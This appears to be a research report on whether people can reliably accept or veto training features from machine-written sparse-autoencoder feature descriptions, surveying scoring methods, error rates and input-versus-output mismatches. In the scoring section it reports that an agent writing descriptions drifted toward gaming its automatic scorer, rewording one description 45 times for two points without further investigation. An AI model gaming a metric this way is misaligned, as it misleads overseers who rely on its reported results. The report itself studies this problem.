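# Can people reliably make training decisions from automatically generated feature descriptions?

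## Features, their descriptions, and the decision a person is asked to make

A feature description is a short phrase, written by a language model, that describes the pattern one small part of another language model responds to. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, began producing these descriptions to understand models. Some developers now also use them before training a model on a dataset. They list the features that the training would strengthen, and a person reads the descriptions and accepts or vetoes each feature.

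Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) built a working version of this in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They used Dolci, a preference dataset in which each prompt has one preferred and one rejected response. Training on it makes the model more likely to write responses like the preferred ones, and the model learns whatever distinguishes them from the rejected ones, whether or not anyone meant to teach it. Dolci is too large for anyone to read in full. It has about 260,000 pairs, according to *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plainer account of the same work by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind it, which is building the method into a product.

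One view shows a group of similar prompts, such as requests for taboo or illicit fiction, with a machine-written summary, a few sample prompts, and the concepts that are more or less common in the preferred responses. In a second view, the user starts from a concept, such as discussion of Judaism and Christianity, and sees where in the dataset the preference labels favour or disfavour it. The user then picks the concepts that the model should not learn, and the developer changes the data or the training to match.

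Some of these decisions are easy. Ai2, the institute that published Dolci, describes a cluster of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Training on Dolci made the model more willing to write it, which nobody would have thought to test for. Vetoing this behavior takes no expertise. Other descriptions are much less informative. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a model of human preferences out of features and lists the ones that stood out on a test of truthful answering. Their labels include "Negation or disagreement" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". A reader cannot tell from the label alone whether vetoing "Negation or disagreement" would make the model less quarrelsome or stop it from correcting false claims.

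### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called activations. The list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a very small research model, and thousands in larger models. Trying to interpret neurons one at a time mostly fails because they tend to be polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated patterns. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more patterns than it has neurons, and so encodes each pattern as a direction across many neurons.

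A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network meant to recover those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used about the simplest form there is, with one formula for the encoder and one for the decoder:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

Here x is the list of activations for one token. Multiplying it by the matrix M and adding the offsets b gives one number per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result, c, records how strongly each feature is active. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions (the f's, which are the rows of M), each multiplied by its strength. Training reduces both the squared difference between x and the reconstruction x̂ and the sum of the strengths in c. The second penalty forces the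 network to use only a few features at a time. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes features from SAEs in which fewer than 60 features, out of many thousands, were active on a typical token.

That training objective does not include concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a characteristic that a text has or lacks and that people can put into words. A feature is interpretable when its values track the presence of a single concept. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between features.

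Researchers also disagree about whether SAE features are the right units. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are legible without a second network to untangle them. If that is right, the entries on the screen would stand for neurons instead of SAE features, though a person would still be reading descriptions of them. Critics also question how useful SAEs are. Across 113 text-classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the raw activations, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs lower priority after results of this kind. Peng and colleagues reply that these tests all start from a concept somebody has already named, whereas SAEs are good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. The veto screen needs both abilities,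 because a person has to find the pond stories and then keep the model from learning them. The second step means acting on a concept that now has a name, and SAEs have a weaker record there.

The number of features also makes manual review difficult. Paulo and colleagues worked with SAEs of about 16,000 and about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, and up to 262,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE covers a single layer. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so using one of the larger SAEs for every layer would give about 5.5 million features. At ten seconds per description, one person would need more than seven working years to read them all, and far longer to write them by hand. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), which sorts features by whether they go with or against human preferences, calls manual interpretation infeasible and uses GPT-4o instead.

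A person can judge only a short list of features, so software has to shorten the list first. An SAE often splits one recognisable behaviour into many narrow features, so Bhalla and colleagues merge features that tend to be active together into clusters. They then rank the clusters by how sharply they separate preferred from rejected responses, and the person is never asked about the ones that rank low.

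### How a description comes about

Having one model describe the parts of another goes back to 2023, when OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo and colleagues later built an open-source pipeline that does this for SAE features, and most work since then follows the same basic steps.

The pipeline first runs a large body of text through the model and records where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of general text, cut into passages of 256 tokens. Even with that much text, 15% of the features in the 131,000-feature dictionary for Gemma never became active, so there were no examples from which to describe them.

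Next, a language model called the explainer receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a phrase describing the pattern it finds. Its instructions ask for a short description, allow it to ignore uninformative examples, and forbid it to list alternative interpretations. The description is therefore one confident phrase even when the excerpts support several interpretations, so its tone is not evidence of how well it fits.

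A feature's description also depends on which excerpts the explainer is shown. The simplest method uses only the texts on which the feature is most active. For one feature, this produced a description about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the full range of the feature's activity showed that it also responds to "buff" and to Buffy, the television vampire slayer, and the broader description predicted its activity much better. But wider sampling can also make a description worse. Another feature responds to passages about food, often leftovers. The explainer identified this from the strongest examples, but from the wider sample it wrote a vague sentence about prepositions, articles and possession that predicted the feature's activity barely better than guessing.

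Last comes a test. A second model, the scorer, receives the description without knowing how the feature actually behaved, and the pipeline checks how much the description helps. Four kinds of score come up repeatedly in the literature:

- **Detection**: the scorer reads a mix of excerpts and picks out those on which the feature should be active. The detection score is the share it gets right, so with equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts a blind guess earns about 0.5.
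- **Fuzzing**: the excerpts come with certain tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks sit on tokens that really activate the feature.
- **Simulation**: the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths.
- **Intervention scoring**: the experimenters change the feature while the model is writing, then measure how much easier the resulting text makes it to guess the description.

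These scores measure different things. One Gemma feature, whose description begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scores 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer recognises the right verbs once they are marked. It scores only 0.43 on detection because such verbs appear nearly everywhere. A description's fluency doesn't predict any of the scores. The second feature in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries got the readable description "actions performed by a subject or object" but a simulation score of −0.11, slightly worse than no relation.

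Intervention scoring may be the most relevant of the four methods for training decisions, because it tests how a feature affects what the model writes. The other three test which texts activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues found a feature with no simple pattern in its inputs that, when active, makes the model produce words related to reputation. More generally, features that scored low on fuzzing tended to score slightly higher on intervention. Someone who vetoes a feature wants to change what the model writes, but the description they see is usually based on texts the model reads.

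Generating and testing descriptions this way is cheap, which explains why the practice has spread. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing descriptions at $200 per million features. Checking them costs more, at about $590 per 100,000 features for detection with an open model and several times that for simulation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) ran the pipeline on 540 features for about $50, of which $45 went on scoring. Newer variants use test results to improve the descriptions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains the model that writes them, using the features' measured activations as the reward, and *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has an agent propose a description, test it on new text and revise it. For their clusters, Bhalla and colleagues had GPT-5-mini summarise randomly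 drawn examples, then browsed the examples themselves to check whether the summaries were accurate.

### Four conditions for a good decision

For a veto to do what the person wants, the description has to be true of the feature, and the person has to understand it and judge correctly whether the concept belongs in the task. The veto also has to have the intended effect on training.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. The buffer description was partly false, and even a careful reader could not have learned about Buffy from it. A true description can also mislead. Paulo and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with a feature for "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". A casual reader might think this feature is about travel, but its texts include "a return of responsibility" and the term "regression".

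Even when a description is clear and accurate, a person must still judge whether the model should learn the concept. Bhalla and colleagues give the example of training that would strengthen refusals. If the model would refuse unsafe prompts, the person should accept the change as a safeguard. If it would refuse harmless requests for advice, the training would make it unhelpful. The concept is the same in both cases, and the description may be too, so their interface ties response concepts to groups of prompts.

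A person can make the right decision and still not get the model they asked for. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold type, others, such as tables and emoji, often declined too. They also tried to suppress four unwanted behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, but the reduction was statistically reliable for only one, invented web links in answers on sensitive topics. Goodfire itself warns that if fitting the data requires a concept, removing a fixed direction for it from the training updates will eventually fail, because the model learns another way to express it.

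If each of the four conditions held nine times in ten, independently of the rest, all four would hold together only about two times in three. No single measurement covers the whole decision. A detection score is evidence about whether the description is true, but not about the later conditions. The quality of the finished model depends on all four, so it can't be used to identify which one failed. Separate bodies of research address the different conditions, so this report discusses them in turn.

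### Who decides

Several quite different kinds of people could be making the training decision, and findings about one kind do not necessarily apply to another.

Interpretability researchers are the people best equipped to doubt a feature's description. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces a model's refusals back to its training, researchers narrowed 12,288 features to 75. Whenever one of these was relevant to the analysis, they inspected its full range of activations by hand and relabelled it if necessary, which is far more checking than reading a phrase and clicking. They kept the tag "(weak)" on some labels to warn that these might be incomplete.

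Goodfire's intended customers are machine-learning practitioners, who know what a preference dataset is and what they want from the model but may never have looked inside an SAE. Subject experts, such as doctors or lawyers, lack that technical knowledge but can say whether a concept ought to influence a diagnosis, for example. Concept bottleneck models, an older design in which a network must route its predictions through named concepts, set a precedent for consulting them, since domain experts originally chose the concepts before training began. Lay people have neither kind of expertise, but their views matter because much of what a general-purpose assistant should learn, such as how blunt to be, when to refuse and what to joke about, is not a technical question. Crowd workers are also the easiest people to recruit for experiments.

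Some developers automate the decision. *Follow the Features* (2026) selects training examples from an automatic ranking of features. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a language model read feature descriptions and selected 11,470 features, which then guided the choice of training data. Automation removes the problem of scale, but a model that sees only the description is no better placed than a person to notice that the description is wrong.

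## How often automatic descriptions are right about when a feature is active

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked by hand the automatic descriptions of the first 50 features of an SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They generated the descriptions with Delphi, the pipeline that Paulo and colleagues built, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as both explainer and scorer. They also wrote their own description of each feature. They judged 19 of the 50 automatic descriptions (38%) to be faulty.

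Under a strict standard, a description counted as faulty unless it accounted for most of the feature's activity, held up on edge cases, had clear limits, and ran to no more than two short sentences. It also had to mention the feature's effect on the model's output if there was a clear one. Seven descriptions were too broad or too narrow. Two were false, including one about short substrings for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". Three were unclear or long-winded, including an 89-word list of weekdays and time ranges for a feature that responds to dates and times in formal event announcements. The remaining seven missed the feature's effect on output.

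The 38% includes faults that don't make a description false, such as running to 89 words or covering a feature's inputs but not its effect on output. Only nine of the 50 descriptions (18%) were wrong about when the feature is active, because they were too broad, too narrow or false. Both figures are uncertain because they come from only 50 features. If those were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52% for faults of any kind, and from 10% to 31% for faults about activity. If the 18% is accurate, a person judging 30 descriptions would see five or six that are wrong about activity, with nothing on the screen to show which ones.

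### Attempts to write better descriptions

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these faults. It could write texts that should or should not activate a feature, compare pairs of texts that differ in one element, amplify the feature while the model was writing, and revise its description based on the results. This worked for some features. For example, Delphi had attributed one feature's activity to the preposition "on", but the agent found that the feature responds to nouns related to television.

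Overall, though, the agent's descriptions were no better than Delphi's. Across 27 features, they averaged 81.6% on a set of automatic scores, against 83.8% for Delphi's, and each method scored best on 13 features. The agent also cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times as much as Paulo and colleagues' ordinary descriptions.

Surprisingly, interpretability researchers did far worse than either automatic method when they described the same 27 features using the same kinds of tools. Their average detection score was 58.0%, against 85.1% for Delphi, and they scored highest on only one feature. For one feature, Delphi's description was just "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5%. The expert noticed that the feature also responds to "thus far" and to the "to" in "to date", but the description that included these details scored 59%.

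Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' descriptions are better and that the scorer mishandles them. A feature's strongest activations often look clean, but more than 98% of its activity is weaker and much messier. A description that covers this weaker activity needs qualifications, which the scoring model handles badly. They have some evidence for this: one expert description scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance, although it predicted the feature's behaviour accurately when they tested it by hand. However, the experts wrote to the reviewers' own five criteria, so the reviewers could be expected to prefer their descriptions. Testing whether a description helps a person, rather than Claude Haiku, requires experiments in which people make the predictions.

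### Can people predict activity from a description?

*SAEExplainer* includes a small experiment of this kind. For each of 50 features, three annotators read a description and two texts on related subjects, then chose the text they thought activated the feature. One text activated it strongly and the other did not activate it at all. The descriptions came from five sources: the explainer the paper introduces, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, a system called Activation Oracles that answers questions about a model's activations, and the default descriptions on Neuronpedia, the public website where many researchers look up features. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, wrote the defaults.

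Guessing alone gets 25 of 50 right, so the raw scores make the descriptions look more accurate than they are. The last column is an estimate of how many features annotators got right because of the description, assuming they guessed on the rest.

| Source of the description | Correct choices out of 50 | Answers not due to guessing |
|---|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 | 31 |
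| GPT-5 | 37.33 | 25 |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 13 |
| Neuronpedia default | 31.00 | 12 |

By this estimate, the default descriptions on the most widely used public site gave people the information they needed for about one feature in four, while the best descriptions did so for about three in four. That difference is large enough to take seriously, but SAEExplainer and Claude differed by three choices in 50, which could easily be chance with three annotators.

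The annotators also knew that exactly one of the two texts activated the feature, so they only had to decide which one fit the description better. Someone who reads "Negation or disagreement" on a veto screen has no pair of texts to compare, and has to judge from the description alone how broadly the feature applies.

Doctors did better still, though on a favourable selection of features. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search system uses to match medical questions with relevant passages. For each of 30 features, five medical experts read the description and one passage, and rated on a four-point scale how likely the passage was to activate the feature. Half of the passages did. The experts' average ratings had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that a random activating passage was rated higher than a random non-activating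 one 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average ratings classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly, and all three errors were activating passages rated as non-activating.

The 30 features were drawn at random from the 60 whose descriptions had scored best in an automatic test of 2,379 features, so the experts saw only features from about the top 2.5%. Selecting features that a scorer could predict removes most of the badly described ones. The experiment supports the claims that people with the right background can use a good description and that the automatic score can find some good ones. It provides very little evidence about descriptions of features chosen for other reasons, as they are in a veto screen. Bhalla and colleagues rank concepts by how sharply they separate preferred from rejected responses, which has no obvious connection with how easy the concepts are to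 describe.

Bouchacourt and Brison also had a small medical language model predict when each of the scored features was active. Its average AUROC was 0.739 on the collection of texts that the descriptions came from, and between 0.62 and 0.68 on five other medical collections. Part of the drop from 0.92 must come from replacing five doctors with one small model, so the share due to selection is unknown. The model also gave lower probabilities to weaker active features, averaging 0.45 for a text's five strongest and 0.21 for those ranked sixteenth to twentieth.

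The largest test with lay people, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), compared five ways of describing neurons in two image classifiers, using 100 neurons from each. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw a description and 15 images and ticked the images that showed the described concept. The researchers calculated how well the ticks correlated with the neuron's activation, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

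Earlier crowd studies showed workers only the images that most activate a neuron and asked whether the description fit. That test is too easy because overly broad descriptions can pass it. If a neuron responds only to lizards, "animal" still fits every image shown. To catch such descriptions, workers also need to see images of animals that leave the neuron inactive, and a fair test needs images from the full range of activation. Having people rate a whole image collection would have cost about $600 per description, so Oikarinen and colleagues used a cheap image model to pick the 90 most informative images for each neuron. They then corrected for that selection and for the workers' errors, which they had estimated at 13%. This reduced the cost of the whole study to $720.

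The correlations were low. Averaged over both classifiers, the best method reached 0.19, the runner-up 0.16, and the other three about 0.12, including both methods that rely on large language models. A correlation of 0.19 means that the described concept accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The correlations were low partly because some workers were careless and partly because the neurons tend to be polysemantic. Oikarinen and colleagues expect language-model methods to do better on SAE features, which more often represent a single concept. But they also attribute those methods' low scores to using only the strongest examples, which led to descriptions that were too specific for the rest, while the winning method chose its descriptions to fit the entire range of activation. That explanation applies just as much to SAE features.

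### Descriptions that are too broad

In SAE research, the more frequent complaint is that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports this problem and adds that the descriptions tend to ignore polysemantic features.

*SAEExplainer* examines a feature in Gemma 2 9B whose default Neuronpedia description mentions coding syntax and web development. A language model used this description to write a sentence about HTML buttons, but the feature's activation on it was zero. The feature responds to the programming language Dart, and a sentence about Dart's core library activated it more strongly than any text in Neuronpedia's records.

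The description "coding" can score well on a detection test even if the feature activates only on passages about the programming language Dart. Suppose, for illustration, that one passage in 25 contains code and one in 10,000 concerns Dart. The test mixes Dart passages with an equal number of random ones, and the scorer predicts that the feature is active whenever a passage contains code. The scorer is right about every Dart passage and 96% of the random ones, for a detection score of 0.98. Yet in the full body of text, only one in 400 of the passages that fit the description would activate the feature. The same problem arises with other rare features, because random passages rarely include the near misses that would show that a description is too broad.

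Ma and colleagues therefore look for inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones. For the Dart feature, these would be passages about Python or HTML, and the description "coding" would do no better than chance at telling them from the active ones. They report that this harder test exposes biases in existing methods.

Another way to catch the fault is to write new texts from the description and check whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* had a model write ten sentences per feature and counted those that pushed the feature above half of its highest recorded activation. With Neuronpedia's default descriptions, between 16% and 38% of the sentences passed, depending on the model and the layer. This threshold is demanding, and a sentence can activate the feature without reaching it. Even so, someone relying on the description would confidently expect these sentences to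 pass.

### Texts that fit the description and leave the feature inactive

Sometimes a more careful description would not have helped, because the feature itself is inconsistent. For example, "harmful requests" may perfectly describe the texts that activate a feature, even though the feature is inactive on a third of harmful requests. This is a failure of sensitivity, which Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* as the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to those known to activate it.

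To measure this, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature, without its description, and asked for ten more of the same kind. They then counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. In early trials they had also included the automatic description in the prompt, but this made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they attributed this to descriptions that were too general, which independently supports the complaint that descriptions are too broad.

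Among 1,347 features from a very wide SAE for Gemma 2 2B, all with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, only 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Of these, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less, meaning that at least 80% of the new texts did not activate the feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne considerably overstate this result when they cite the work as finding poor sensitivity in most interpretable features.

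The 6% may still be too low for features in general. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare to supply 15 examples and features that stopped responding when they cut the examples to about 20 tokens. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. The excluded features disproportionately depend on longer context. Many behaviours a developer might want to veto, such as a patronising tone or a refusal that builds up over a paragraph, seem likely to depend on longer context too.

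The researchers used a blind comparison to check whether the new texts failed to activate the feature because GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad imitations. Annotators saw a feature's examples alongside one further text and rated how well it matched, without knowing where it came from. They rated 79% of the failed imitations as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. So a person usually could not have told from reading a failed imitation that it would not activate the feature.

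One known cause is feature absorption. Training penalizes an SAE for every active feature, so if it has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training can suppress the mathematics feature whenever the algebra feature is active. The description "mathematics" still fits every text in the feature's examples, but the feature misses algebra. More features create more opportunities for absorption, which fits another of Tian and colleagues' results. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Wider SAEs give a person more specific concepts to accept or veto, but their descriptions are a little less dependable on average.

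### Other languages and scripts

Descriptions rarely mention a language, so readers naturally assume that "violent content" covers violent content in every language. Karne (2026) tested this assumption with Serbian in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss, so a researcher can change the script while keeping every word the same.

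Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and looked for features in Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. The two texts share no script or wording, so a feature active on both is probably responding to the meaning. He kept the features whose Neuronpedia descriptions named a topic or meaning, checked whether they were active on the same sentence in Serbian, and counted a miss for each one that was inactive.

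The features failed to activate on the Serbian sentences up to four times as often as on English rewordings, and on Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as on Latin script. The gap between English and Serbian widened in the later layers. The pattern was the same whether Claude Sonnet or the weaker Gemini Flash Lite wrote the descriptions, so a better explainer is unlikely to remove it.

Choosing features by their response to English and Russian favours those languages, so Karne treats the gap between them and Serbian as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem because the words, meaning and feature selection are the same for both. The features still respond less often to Cyrillic than to Latin. Karne's explanation is that the descriptions reflect how features behave in the languages and scripts that dominate training. If so, a person making decisions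 about a multilingual dataset would be judging a feature mostly by its behaviour in English, and the description would not indicate this.

### What a high score is worth

Developers cannot run experiments like these on every feature, so they look at automatic scores. Heap and colleagues reported at ICLR 2026 that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers can score about as well as SAEs trained on real ones. A randomly initialised transformer has learned nothing, so its features should be worthless as a guide to what a model knows, but the scores do not reveal this.

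Text has patterns of its own, and even a random network turns the same word into similar numbers each time. An SAE could pick out "so far" or the names of the months from those numbers alone. The description would then be accurate and deserve its high score, but the score would be evidence of patterns in the text. It would not show that the model had learned the concept or used it, which is what matters to someone deciding what a model should learn.

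Bouchacourt and Brison's results support the same conclusion. They compared descriptions from a language model with plain lists of the words most distinctive of the texts that activate each feature, which a computer can find by counting. The word lists predicted activity about as well on the original texts, with a correlation of 0.439 against 0.440 for the descriptions, and were never more than about 0.02 behind on the other collections. The scoring test therefore barely distinguishes a sentence that explains a concept from a list of words.

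Scores also depend on who does the scoring. Bouchacourt and Brison had three small language models predict activity from the same descriptions for the same texts. The correlation between two models' predictions ranged from 0.49 to 0.83, depending on the pair of models and the collection, and the description of an individual feature could score well with one model and badly with another. In one of the two image classifiers that Oikarinen and colleagues studied, which method ranked second depended on the statistical assumption they used to combine the workers' answers. Some low scores are also mistakes. Tian and colleagues inspected features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores and found that most of them made sense.

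Optimising descriptions for the score makes the problem worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that everything they tried drifted towards gaming the scorer. Their agent once reworded a description 45 times to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature any further. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both the agent and Delphi.

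Defenders of scoring can reply that these problems matter little if the scores are used only to compare descriptions within one fixed pipeline. The same scorer judges both candidates on the same texts with the same bias, so the better one should still score higher. Decent evidence supports this. For both of Oikarinen and colleagues' classifiers, an automatic score picked the same best method as the Mechanical Turk workers did, and for the second it ranked all five methods in the same order. In *SAEExplainer*, the sources whose descriptions produced more activating sentences also helped the annotators more, apart from a near tie at the bottom.

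The reply holds for descriptions of a similar kind, but not for the expert descriptions of the 27 Gemma features. Those went through the same pipeline as Delphi's and came last, quite possibly because they were more careful. The reply also doesn't justify using a score as an absolute standard. A developer who shows people only features that score above 0.8 has no good grounds for telling them that the descriptions are 80% reliable, or even that the excluded descriptions were worse.

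### The explainers of 2026

Most explainers still work by reading examples, but a newer approach has a language model describe a feature's direction itself. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, add the direction to the model's activations partway through the model, then train the later layers to produce a description. The trained model can describe a new feature without anyone first running millions of tokens of text to find out when the feature is active. The approach is also meant to give less superficial descriptions, because they come from what the feature encodes and not from what a few dozen excerpts happen to share.

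So far there is little evidence that the new descriptions are more accurate. Meng and colleagues had a language model judge whether each one agreed with the description on Neuronpedia. For directions from layer 16 of their largest model, Gemma 3 27B, the descriptions agreed for 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% of the features in three test sets. The 80.5% comes from a set of 200 features with low index numbers, which the training of these SAEs prioritises. Agreement was much lower for smaller models and later layers. At layer 53 of the 27B model, it ranged from 24.5% to 51.5% with the most training data used there.

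Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the reference descriptions does not establish correctness. The references are a weakness because they come from strongly activating examples, the method that the new approach is supposed to improve on. If the Neuronpedia description is "coding" and the new one is "Dart", the judge may well count the improvement as an error. The researchers filtered out features with incoherent examples or poorly supported descriptions, which makes the references more trustworthy but also means that the test sets contain the easier features, much as the doctors' test sets did.

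*SAEExplainer* also starts from the feature's direction, but it is a more convincing improvement because its training rewards descriptions that lead to activating texts. Its descriptions led to a higher share of activating sentences than its best competitor's in all six layers tested, by roughly 3 to 9 percentage points. When the researchers let the explainer choose among more candidate descriptions during training, they got more activating sentences, but the descriptions matched the feature's effect on the model's output less well.

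The annotators' results are the most relevant to people who have to read the descriptions. Replacing GPT-4o-mini's default descriptions with Claude Sonnet 4.5's raised the number of correct choices by almost ten in 50, and replacing Claude's with SAEExplainer's added three more. Most of the annotators' measured gain therefore came from using a stronger general model to write the descriptions, which required no new method. Some layers remain hard for every explainer. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, the best result was SAEExplainer's, and only 27% of the sentences written from its descriptions passed the activation test.

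## Why a correct description can still lead to a wrong veto

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when researchers amplify it. The paper concludes that the feature promotes the concept of war in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". "Business competition" and "war" are therefore both true descriptions of it. A person who read only the first would probably accept the feature even if they wanted a less belligerent model, while a person who read only the second might veto it and make the model worse at discussing tariffs.

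### What activates a feature and what it changes

An SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, while its decoder determines which direction the feature adds to the model's activations. The usual descriptions cover only the encoder's side. To describe the other side, Gur-Arieh and colleagues take the feature's direction f and calculate a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

scores = W · norm(f)

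Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns the model's last activations into next-token predictions. The feature should make the highest-scoring tokens more likely, and an explainer summarises those tokens in a phrase. A second method amplifies the feature on random passages and records which tokens' scores change most.

The researchers then tested how well each kind of description predicts a feature's effect. A judge model read a description and three sets of texts, one written with that feature amplified and two with other features amplified, and had to pick the matching set. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with the usual descriptions, 57% with descriptions based on the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens, and about 66% with descriptions that combined both kinds of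 evidence. The combined descriptions were also better at predicting which texts activate the feature, so there is little reason to show people only one kind.

Examining a feature's effect on the model's output also helps when the feature was never active in the text sample, so there are no excerpts to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built new prompts from the tokens that such features promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the supposedly dead features in one type of SAE, but only 9% in another.

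Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input-side and output-side descriptions of 100 features by hand, using features whose descriptions had passed both kinds of test. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output-side description was more general, and for another 23%, the two covered different but related aspects, such as business and war. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation.

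Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found more disagreement in *From Input to Output*. They had an agent write and test both descriptions, then compared them for 215 Gemma 2 2B features on which both had passed. The meanings differed for 70.7% of the features. For 63.7%, the meanings were different but related. One of these features is active on "tourism" and promotes the names of destinations like Malibu and Puglia. For the other 7%, the researchers could not establish a connection. One of those is active on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

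Many of the related cases are unsurprising. A feature for trucks promotes "freight" and "loading", so a person who vetoed it after reading "trucks" would get roughly what they expected. More worryingly, Neuronpedia describes one feature as being about isolation and individualism, and the feature does respond to the word "alone", but amplifying it promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Someone trying to remove cruel language would have no reason to veto it from that description. The mismatch would probably change a decision for well under 70.7% of features, but neither study measured this.

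### Features that barely change the output

Some accurately described features have almost no direct effect on what the model writes next. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied this by steering, or strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. Their input score measures how much the tokens that activate a feature overlap with the tokens its direction promotes. Their output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of those promoted tokens after a neutral opening, "In my experience,".

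Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately did not make the model write about anything primary, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but the tokens that activate it most strongly are not hair words, so a description based on them would be unlikely to mention hair.

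In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the opposite. Features in between tended to score low on both. About 60% of all features had output scores below 0.01. However, testing with a single neutral opening could miss features that matter only in particular contexts.

Choosing features by output score improved steering, but by less than the two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report on AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text from 0 to 2. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, their filtered features scored 0.546, against 0.191 in the benchmark's original results. But their unfiltered features already scored 0.293 in the same setup, so filtering itself slightly less than doubled the score. At layer 31, filtering raised the score by only about a fifth, from 0.387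 to 0.470. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead of steering scored above 1.

A veto removes a feature's influence, whereas most steering experiments amplify it. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tested removal. They found features whose direction promotes a tight cluster of tokens, such as different forms of "trust", and set them to zero one at a time. They compared each with another feature of similar strength that was active at the same position but had no such cluster. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the feature with the cluster changed the score of its main token more than removing the other feature did, usually by much more. If a feature has a clear output cluster, a description of that cluster is therefore a fair guide to the immediate effect of removing the feature.

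Only about a quarter of Gemma 2's features met this standard, and that share depends on the researchers' thresholds. It probably underestimates how many features have an output effect that people could describe, because one criterion requires the promoted tokens to have similar spellings. The tourism feature, which promotes tokens such as Malibu and Puglia, would probably fail that criterion.

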